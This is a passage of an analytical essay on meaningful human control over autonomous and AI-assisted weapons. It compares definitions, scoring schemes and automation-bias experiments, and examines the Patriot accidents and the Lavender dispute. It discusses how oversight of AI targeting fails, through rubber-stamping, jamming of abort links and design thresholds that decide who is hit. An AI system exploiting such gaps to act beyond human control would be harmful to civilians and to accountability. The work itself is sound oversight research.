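| United Kingdom | Provide appropriate oversight and context-appropriate involvement | Counting work done before fielding as part of control |
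| NATO | Exercise judgement and care, and accept clear responsibility | A responsible officer who has no means of stopping the weapon |
| UN expert group (2026) | Exercise control and judgement so that use complies with the law of war | A weapon whose individual choices nobody can trace or explain |

Suppose a unit launches a Dunlin with its radio link switched off, so that nobody can call off the attack. American officials could probably accept this if a commander had weighed the risks first. British officials would have to explain what "oversight" meant once the Dunlin was in the air. NATO might require only that somebody was clearly accountable for the launch.

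The UN text would not settle the matter, because states that joined the consensus read it differently. In an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey says that the words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia wanted states to choose their own forms of control, while Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control. The chair said there that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its likely effects. A commander might well understand how Dunlins behave in general even if no one could later explain why one of them chose a particular lorry.

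### What control has to achieve

Philosophers and lawyers have tried to supply the content that Moyes left out. The most influential attempt is by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who in 2018 adapted a theory of free will and moral responsibility to autonomous systems. They proposed two conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, state as follows:

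- **Tracking:** the people and software together must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** the system's behaviour, abilities and possible effects must be traceable to at least one person, among those who design or interact with it, who has a proper moral and technical understanding of it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity. A weapon system that tracks moral reasons would change its behaviour when those reasons change. If families start to flee along a road inside the Dunlin's search box, that is a reason to stop. The system tracks that reason if a new image reaches the commander and she withdraws permission. If the image never arrives and the Dunlin attacks, the system has failed to track the reason, even if everyone followed orders.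 Tracing fails if nobody involved understands both what a recognition score of 0.9 means and what a mistake would do to the people on the road.

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, instead count human control as meaningful only if people fill three roles. The first is a "fail-safe actor", who keeps a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. The second is an "accountability attractor", whom a court could hold criminally responsible if the weapon causes a breach of the law. The third is a "moral agency enactor", who ensures that people, not machines, make decisions about the lives, bodies and property of those in the conflict, including enemy soldiers.

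How closely people must be involved then depends on the weapon and its use. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a supervisor can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks within aims that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

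The Dunlin is at level 4 while its radio works and moves to level 5 when the enemy jams the signal. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that states write if-then rules to match levels to circumstances. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming objects in a predictable setting, then level 4 is enough. The rules would depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works, including whether it loiters or learns. Closer control would be the default, and states could relax it only by international agreement.

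### Whose judgement, and for what purpose

These accounts do not specify who has to exercise control. A three-part series in *International Law Studies* argues that developers, commanders and operators all do, at different times. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security, is its author's summary of the argument. Developers exercise judgement when they choose training data, a learning method and the layout of a display. Legal advisers therefore need to be involved from the start, or engineers will in effect settle legal questions alone.

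Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against what. They also oversee training, maintenance and software updates. They need to know the weapon's risks thoroughly, but they don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bullet. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop an attack that is going wrong. In some ways they have the least control of the three groups, since they may be tired, overloaded or too slow to keep up with the machine, yet people in public debate often treat them as the main safeguard.

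Davidovic (2025), who leads the PRIO project, argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that people can exercise control in various ways and that policies need to classify these carefully. She distinguishes the purposes, types and targets of human involvement (PRIO, 2025). On this view, a policy should state why it involves a person, what that person does, and what the involvement is meant to govern.

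The Dunlin's abort command, for instance, is meant to prevent a wrongful attack. The type of involvement is live supervision, and its target is a single flight. When a lawyer reviews a new version of the recogniser, the purpose is to keep the weapon lawful, the type is approval before use, and the target is software that may guide thousands of flights. A ministry that promises "human control" without these details could cut the lawyer's review and point to the abort command as evidence that nothing has changed.

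### Approving a strike within seconds

The Cove describes a hypothetical commander who receives a target recommendation at 02:47. An ally's software produced it with a confidence score of 0.94, using intelligence from analysts the commander has never met. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer can use 30 of them. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

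In an April 2024 investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that personnel approved recommendations from Israel's Lavender system after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the investigation's figures baseless and said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence to aid human analysis. The dispute remains unresolved.

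Under Article 36's original wording, an officer who approves each strike controls individual attacks. This arrangement is also at level 3 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, above a supervised Dunlin. But an officer who can consult only the software's own label, score and image is a poor fail-safe, because a single mistake can affect all three. The officer's signature lets a court hold someone responsible, though perhaps unfairly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, and this officer has the authority but little of the ability.

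Wood's criticism is harsher. He calls software "will-offloading" if people defer to it instead of deciding for themselves, and he thinks decision-support systems are especially likely to have this effect because operators see the machine's recommendation before they form their own judgment. In his view, a person who merely defers has stopped acting as an agent. He accepts that good design and training can prevent this. Finding out how often it happens requires experiments on operators.

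The number of seconds available doesn't by itself determine whether human control is meaningful. A ship's crew with a missile coming towards them may have less time than The Cove's commander, but their decision is far simpler if no civilians are near. Whether the person could find a reason to refuse matters more. The Cove proposes that before every such strike, a legal officer ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. If the unit has no such evidence, requiring approval delays the strike and records who approved it, but adds very little checking.

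### Limits on the weapon but no live operator

Wood argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. They can limit what it carries and how far it flies, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. They can also restrict where and when it is used and what kind of target it attacks. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but may mistake bulldozers for tanks. A responsible unit would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still in the field. Wood borrows a distinction from the writer Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop but do not need to be in the firing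 loop.

Wood therefore believes that campaigners ask for the wrong thing. A demand for direct control over every attack would rule out missile defences that arm their own interceptors faster than anyone could approve them. It could even rule out a shell that scatters smaller warheads, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions where each will land. He calls such a demand a "ban in disguise". The ban is barely disguised, as he partly concedes, because the same groups openly campaign for one.

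Amoroso and Tamburrini share his objection to a single rule for all weapons and would allow supervised missile defences. But they reject the view, which they attribute to the Dutch government, that limits set at the planning stage can generally replace supervision. Such limits can work against a fixed target that planners have already mapped, but they work less well against targets that turn up during the flight. A later version of the Harpy can search for up to nine hours, long enough for the enemy to move a radar from open country to a schoolyard.

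Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, offers a way to judge how tight the limits must be. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. If the box covers empty farmland where somebody saw a launcher minutes ago, an order to search will nearly always end with the launcher destroyed or with no attack. If the box contains a building site, the same order will sometimes end with a crane lorry destroyed. The commander then still controls whether a Dunlin goes out, but not what it hits. A commander who doesn't know about the building site can't tell whether she controls what the Dunlin hits.

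Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further and expect autonomous weapons to fail the tracking condition altogether, because the weapons cannot follow legal reasoning or adapt to whatever is morally relevant around them. Wood replies with the example of a thermostat that cools his office before a visit from a colleague whose medical condition means he will fall ill in a cold room. The thermostat cannot take this into account, but Wood says he still controls it and has simply failed in his duty to his colleague. In the same way, a person who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, but uses it with gross negligence.

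The wording used by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offers a good answer to the thermostat example. They apply the tracking condition to people and software together, so the thermostat does not need to understand medicine if somebody who does can change the setting. Wood's gunman also shows a weakness in Wood's own definition. If someone can fire blindly and still be in control, then knowing that a weapon is under control barely helps a commander decide whether to launch it. But Wood treats control as a minimum condition, and he also requires users to know a weapon well enough to foresee its effects. He rules out weapons that keep learning in the field.

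His contrast between dangerous recommendations and well-limited weapons is harder to maintain when a unit uses both. A targeting officer who relies on Tally's list may set careful limits around a place he had no independent reason to search.

### A threshold set months earlier

An engineer sets the Dunlin's recognition threshold long before any launch. Suppose that with a strict threshold the Dunlin recognises 80 of every 100 launchers and mistakes 2 of every 100 other lorries for launchers. With a looser threshold, it recognises 95 launchers and mistakes 10 other lorries. Suppose also that a search box holds one launcher and 20 other lorries, that the Dunlin meets them in random order, and that its errors are independent of one another.

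| Threshold | Hits the launcher | Hits another lorry | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Loose | 40% | 59% | 1% |

The loose threshold meets the contract's requirement of 95 launchers in every 100. But the Dunlin attacks the first vehicle that scores high enough, so the loose threshold also makes it nearly three times as likely to destroy a harmless lorry and less likely to destroy the launcher. The engineer's choice of threshold may affect who dies more than anything the operator does on the day.

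The *International Law Studies* series counts design as a form of human control. The obvious objection is that every weapon, even a landmine, would then be under human control, because somebody designed it. A government could remove a weapon's operators, cite its engineers and claim to have kept control throughout the lifecycle. The final UN report, which omits earlier references to design and development, does little to prevent this, although it keeps measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

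The series' author replies that states must specify who exercises judgement, when and where, and warns against assuming that humans have control at a stage where in practice they may not. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set stricter tests. They want designers to define the situations in which a system ought to operate, as well as those in which it can. People and software need compatible representations of the situation. A person's responsibility has to match their ability and authority, and what the software does must be explicitly linked to the actions of people who know they are morally responsible.

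Many engineers would fail those tests. An engineer who believes he is tuning a product to meet a contract lacks the awareness, and if he cannot change the contract, he also lacks the authority. The official who wrote "95 in 100" into the requirements has more control than he does, whether or not she realises it. Wood suggests letting the people who launch a weapon set the confidence threshold themselves. A commander could then require a higher score near a building site, provided someone had explained what the scores meant.

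Even a well-documented chain of decisions can fail the tracing condition. The engineer knows what the threshold does but has never heard of the building site, while the commander knows about the site but not the threshold. Together they have all the necessary knowledge, but no single person has the moral and technical understanding that tracing requires. Spreading judgement over many people therefore makes it more important that the warnings about crane lorries reach the unit.

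Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived their tests by brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated them with self-driving cars and hiring software. Nobody has shown that applying the tests to a weapon reduces mistaken attacks, but they give a reviewer grounds to tell a ministry that a particular decision does not count as control.

### Whether the term is too vague

Arthur Holland Michel uses an example close to the engineer's threshold to argue against the whole concept of meaningful human control. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Holland Michel (2026) observes that some people take meaningful control to require a hand on the trigger, while others would accept an engineer's coding of a targeting function. He thinks a word that covers both is useless for reaching international agreement.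 He also finds the word too passive, because a military can install a stop button and appoint a responsible chain of command and still have nobody who is obliged to pay attention.

One proposal is "mindful" control, which requires the user to be present, undistracted and aware of their own biases and tiredness. A weapon's display could help by requiring the user to check other sources for signs of civilians before approving an attack. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user was attentive or had trusted the AI uncritically.

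This standard is useful for the officer with 90 seconds, but less so for the other two cases. Holland Michel is right that a button nobody intends to press is worth little. But a mindful commander whose image of an empty road is 25 minutes old will still send a Dunlin towards the families who have since arrived. Attention is also hard to prove afterwards, whereas a log can record whether a radio link worked or who changed a threshold.

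Defenders of the older term can also say that its vagueness was useful because it kept governments with incompatible aims in the same talks. The term has also acquired much more content since 2013. But two governments can endorse it and mean different things, as Turkey and Austria do with the newer UN wording. Davidovic shares Holland Michel's complaint about vague calls for control but draws a different lesson. If a policy states the purpose, type and target of each person's involvement, the adjective before "control" matters less.

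### Putting a number on control

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) try to remove the vagueness by scoring cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. One of their cases is Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges.

| Dimension | Question | Weight | Stuxnet's score | Weight × score |
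|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Has the state documented how the weapon behaves? | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 |
| Predict | Can it list the possible targets in advance? | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.138 |
| Override | Can someone stop the weapon? | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.087 |
| Time | Is there time to step in? | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| Audit | Can outsiders review its actions afterwards? | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.44 |

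The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian. It is 0.875 when that chance is 85 per cent, and 0.98 for wholly civilian targets. These figures also assume that military advantage must outweigh harm by at least 15 to 1, a ratio no court has adopted.

The authors chose the weights themselves and describe them as illustrative. They gave the most weight to Override because the EU's AI Act and ICRC guidance both emphasise the ability to interrupt a system. They looked for a published study in which experts had weighted these dimensions but found none. They designed a panel of 8 to 15 experts to do so, but did not convene it. Their main negative finding doesn't depend on the weights, because all eleven real operations they scored fall short on every dimension.

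The only system to pass was a hypothetical, carefully governed program for defending networks, which scored 0.91. When three copies of a large language model scored the cases independently, all three gave it between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark. The closeness of their scores is weak evidence that the scores are right, because copies of the same model can share the same errors, just as a Dunlin cannot confirm Tally's output if both use the same recogniser.

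Changing the weights can also decide the argument between Wood and his opponents. A weapon that nobody can stop after launch, but that earns full marks on everything else, scores 0.70 when Override is weighted at 0.30 and fails against the pass mark of 0.875. If Override's weight falls to 0.10, lower than any value Nayak and colleagues tried, and the other weights rise in proportion, the weapon scores 0.90 against a pass mark of about 0.86 and passes. They guard against this by requiring a separate check on each dimension. But any system that passes all five checks must also pass on the total, so the total cannot change the result.

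## Why human control can fail in practice

An override is only useful if the operator notices that something is wrong and has the time and confidence to act. Even when the override works, conscientious operators often fail to use it when they should. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

Automation bias can lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when Tally mislabels a crane lorry and a targeting officer accepts the label. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. If Tally raises no alert about families on a road, for example, the officer may not think to look for them.

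People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Simply telling operators to distrust their software is therefore not a safe remedy for overtrust.

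### How a reviewer stops reviewing

Militaries want AI in targeting partly because it lets fewer people handle more targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Some of the people Maven replaced could presumably have noticed mistakes.

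A heavy workload can make review ineffective even if the reviewer has no bias. If a careful check of one Tally recommendation takes ten minutes, an officer can check 48 in an eight-hour shift. If Tally produces 240 in that shift, she can check only one in five, and if her commander expects the strikes to go ahead, she will approve most of the others unchecked.

Suppose also that 100 of the recommendations that reach such officers over several weeks are wrong. The table shows how many get past them.

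| What the reviewer does | Wrong recommendations that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Checks every one and catches 90% | 10 |
| Defers in 80% of cases and catches 90% of the rest | 82 |
| Defers in 80% of cases and catches 99% of the rest | About 80 |
| Defers in 40% of cases and catches 90% of the rest | 46 |

Of the 82 errors that get through, nobody checked 80, and the officer checked the other 2 but missed them. If a reviewer defers in a share *d* of cases and catches a share *c* of the errors in the cases she checks, the share of errors that gets through is *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *c*). Making her better at checking hardly helps while she defers most of the time. The figures are invented, but in all four cases a ministry could truthfully state that an officer approved every strike.

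People also defer more to a machine that is usually right. An officer who has checked 50 recommendations in a row without finding an error tends to look less closely at the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Making a system more accurate could therefore fail to reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers. If 10 in 100 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 90 per cent of them, one gets through. If an upgrade cuts the errors to 2 in 100 but reviewers then catch only 40 per cent, an average of 1.2 get through.

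Displays can make this worse by hiding uncertainty. Tally's image of an empty road looks equally convincing whether it is one minute old or 25. An officer cannot tell from a score of 0.94 whether the software was trained on many vehicles like this one or on nothing similar. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how people put less effort into looking for other explanations when a recommendation is fluent and coherent. The article is about surgeons, but a well-written intelligence summary could have the same effect on a targeting officer.

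Tally may make some of the most important choices before the officer sees anything. She can reject any target on its list, but she can't notice a better one that Tally left out, and the evidence she uses to check the list comes largely from Tally. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as moving sensing, targeting and parts of judgement deeper into the system. In theory, this frees people for larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful, but an officer who no longer handles the raw data may lack the facts to answer them.

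She may also lose the ability to do the work without the software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which people classified images with help from a biased AI and then continued alone. They kept making the AI's mistakes at a rate that did not decline, and even carried the bias over to ambiguous images. The researchers suspected that participants had learned the AI's rule for sorting the images. The experiment was short and didn't measure how skills decay over years, but it suggests that if jamming cuts off Tally, its users may not simply return to their earlier judgement.

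### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser then recommended an answer, and they could keep their own answer or switch.

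The survey presented the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants received no advice in some of the ten rounds.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of switching after advice from the algorithm was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants also switched somewhat more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features of the aircraft, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time.

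Switching isn't always a mistake, since good advice can correct a wrong answer. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by accepting a well-tested adviser's answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of how much harm deferring does. Junior air-defence personnel do have to identify aircraft, but unlike the participants, they are trained for it and their mistakes can kill people.

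### Random advice on simulated killing

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured accuracy more directly. They asked 135 American undergraduates, and then 423 American adults online, to play the operator of an armed drone. Before starting, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

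In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each photograph marked the place as enemy or civilian. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire. They didn't know that the robot's advice was random.

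| Measure | Undergraduates | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The undergraduates who changed their minds were no more confident afterwards, so many apparently deferred without being convinced. When the robot agreed with undergraduates and they repeated their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points, even though the robot's agreement was worthless. An officer could gain the same false assurance from a Dunlin whose recogniser repeats Tally's mistake.

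The researchers made the task hard enough to leave people unsure and never told them whether they were right, so participants could not learn that the robot was useless. A military unit should have better evidence about its software, though it may also have little reliable information about what its strikes hit. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures and call for studies with trained personnel. Their figures show how far uncertain people can defer to a robot, but they are not an error rate for targeting officers.

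### Cadets and radiologists

Kahn and colleagues came closer to a military sample in May 2025. They gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the predicted rate of switching to a wrong AI answer was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

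This is encouraging, but it isn't a test of military training. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. They also took part three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Statistical adjustments for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI can't remove all these differences. The cadets also weren't serving officers under fire.

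The rates also seem to include trials in which a person had already made the same mistake as the AI. If so, they understate how often bad advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. The study's algorithm aversion rate, about 45 per cent in both groups, has a similar problem. Roughly half the advice was correct, so if the rate is a share of all trials, people would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. The figure probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

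Some evidence comes from experienced medical professionals doing their own jobs. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
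|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the software's suggestion was wrong. The radiologists could examine the mammogram itself, whereas an officer reviewing a target may see only what the software has selected. But the experiment included far more wrong suggestions than good software should make, and it was designed to encourage trust in the software.

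Other studies of professionals have found much less deference. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks quickly. All four of the others used experts on tasks that matched their work, and three more studies of this kind found much weaker evidence of the bias. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a sample of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, which the paper contrasts with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI.

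A trained targeting officer may therefore defer less often than an online volunteer. But in some of these studies, conditions such as a familiar task and an incentive to review the advice properly protected experts, and a busy targeting cell can lose those conditions.

Asking officers whether they defer to a machine's advice won't establish whether they do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, no participant who received advice from a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals. Their accounts may be accurate for moral dilemmas, where people have strong views of their own. But the nurses also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, and they still accepted half of them.

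### Accidents that no single part explains

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce accidents however careful their operators are. He attributed this to the unplanned interactions that Leveson's STPA is used to find, and to tight coupling, in which one step follows another so quickly that people have no time to notice and contain a fault. Small faults can then combine into a disaster. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, had two such accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

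On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, identified several contributing causes:

- The Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, so they were very broad.
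- The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.
- The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, which left the crew without the wider picture of the airspace.
- The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

If any one of these factors had been different, the Tornado might well have landed. A person approved the launch, but nearly everything they could see or remember from training supported that decision.

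The second accident came ten days later, when Patriot radars showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers but did not intend it to fire yet. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, killing the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. If there are 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, a system that mistakes one friendly aircraft in 4,000 for a missile will give as many false alarms as true ones, and a crew that trusts every alarm will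 be wrong half the time.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the 2003 Patriot accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because of a habit of defaulting to automatic settings. The Patriot did not depend on machine learning at the time. Machine learning software adds further difficulties because it can fail abruptly in unfamiliar conditions and its errors are harder to explain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that overtrust makes such failures harder to detect in the field.

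The Dunlin's connections could cause a similar accident. Suppose the enemy jams its radio just as Tally receives a new image of families on the road. Tally works, the operator is alert and the commander withdraws permission at once, but the order can't reach the Dunlin. Testing each part separately wouldn't reveal this danger. STPA might, if somebody asked what happens when the commander withdraws permission after the link is lost.

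### The dispute over Lavender

Reviewers may also let wrong recommendations through because their commanders have decided to accept them, as may have happened with Israel's Lavender system. In an April 2024 investigation by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, Israeli intelligence officers alleged that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. They said the army approved wide use of its lists after checking a sample of several hundred and finding the system about 90 per cent accurate. They also said reviewers often spent only 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

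If both figures were right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. The check the officers described, confirming that a target was male, would have excluded some wrongly marked women but no male civilians. Even an attentive reviewer using this check would therefore have missed most of the errors.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's directives.

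Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. They mention this only in a footnote and say the wider controversy is beyond the scope of their paper, so the paper can't establish what happened in individual reviews.

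The two accounts may be closer than they seem. If commanders accept a 10 per cent error rate and want many targets quickly, an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds may be doing what they expect. The quick approval would then reflect a policy decision more than automation bias, and training the officer to be sceptical wouldn't change that policy. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue, in general terms, that if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, senior leaders are at fault.

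The dispute would be easier to resolve with records of how long each review lasted, what else the analyst consulted and how many recommendations analysts rejected. If a system has a known error rate of 10 per cent, a rejection rate near zero would show that reviews caught few of its errors, even if analysts had examined every recommendation.

### How well the remedies work

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on accidents involving air defences, airliners and Tesla's Autopilot, and concludes that training, design and better processes can reduce automation bias. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) collects more detailed proposals from 47 lawyers, soldiers, engineers and other specialists. These include realistic exercises with unexpected situations, displays that show when software is failing, limits on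 speed, and checks against other intelligence. The proposals are expert opinions, and the experiments support some better than others.

The best military evidence on training is that cadets switched to wrong answers less than half as often as civilians. This is a large difference, but training may not have caused all of it, because the cadets were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The nine-country survey also gives a reason to be wary of short courses. People with some knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with almost none, perhaps because they knew enough to be impressed but too little to see its limits. Practice in finding the mistakes the software actually makes is probably more useful than a general introduction to AI.

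Telling people that software makes mistakes seems to have little effect by itself. The robot in the drone experiments introduced itself as fallible, and participants still changed most of their answers when it disagreed. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. The cadets did take such information into account, switching nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described it as still in testing. But a label can help only if it is accurate for the current conditions, and a Dunlin "extensively tested" over summer farmland may be untested in snow.

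Adding explanations to a display has mixed results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. The same review finds that people defer more when a recommendation is hard to verify. It would therefore make more sense for Tally to show the original image, its age and any conflicting intelligence than a written justification for its choice. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would help a targeting officer. Making the software seem less human had only a small effect in the online drone experiment, where participants changed 65.1 per cent of their answers when a machine gave its advice as text and 67.9 per cent when a talking humanoid robot gave it.

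Some designers want officers to record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. This should at least show how often the software changes their minds. But participants in both the aircraft and drone experiments did this, and many still abandoned correct answers. Holbrook and colleagues suggest stronger measures, such as a compulsory period of deliberation, or showing advice only when the user asks for it. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but that result is not enough to estimate their effect in war.

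**Enforced delay.** The British inquiry found that the Patriot's software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, which gives some support for enforced delay. But waiting can be fatal if the target really is a missile, so one of the specialists Nadibaidze quotes would make an exception for defence against fast incoming threats. Elsewhere, a delay is only useful if new information can arrive or the officer has something to check. Delay also adds to the workload. If a unit imposes it without cutting the number of recommendations, a queue will build up and officers will be under pressure to clear it.

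None of these experiments tested a second reviewer, so the following figures are hypothetical calculations. If two officers check every recommendation, each catches 90 per cent of errors, and their mistakes are independent, only 1 of 100 wrong recommendations gets past both. If each officer instead defers to the system in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the other, and catches 90 per cent of errors in the rest, about 67 get through. If the second officer simply trusts the first one's approval, all 82 that the first officer approves get through. A second review helps most when the second officer doesn't know the first one's answer and has access to different evidence, and least when both officers are hurrying through the same list.

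Limiting how many recommendations reach each officer may be a cheaper remedy. In the earlier example, a cap of 48 per shift would let her check every one. If she caught 90 per cent of the errors, only 10 of every 100 would get through. Commanders would have to accept fewer targets or assign five times as many reviewers, losing some of the savings that made Tally attractive.

Units can also measure the problem. During exercises, instructors could plant known errors among Tally's recommendations, such as a crane lorry with a high score, and count how many the officers approve. They should do this late in a long shift, at the pace the unit expects in war, because a fresh officer with ten recommendations will catch more errors than she would under those conditions. If the officers approve most of the planted errors, the ministry can't count their approval as a safeguard until it changes the workload,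 the display or the evidence available to them.

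## Language-model agents in the targeting process

Planted errors can show what officers do with Tally's list, but not what Tally did before producing it, such as which radar track it discarded or which two sightings it treated as one lorry. Engineers settle most of these choices in advance in older targeting software. An LLM-based agent (a large language model with tools and memory that plans and carries out multi-step tasks) would make many of them during the battle.

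### How an agent would combine sensor data

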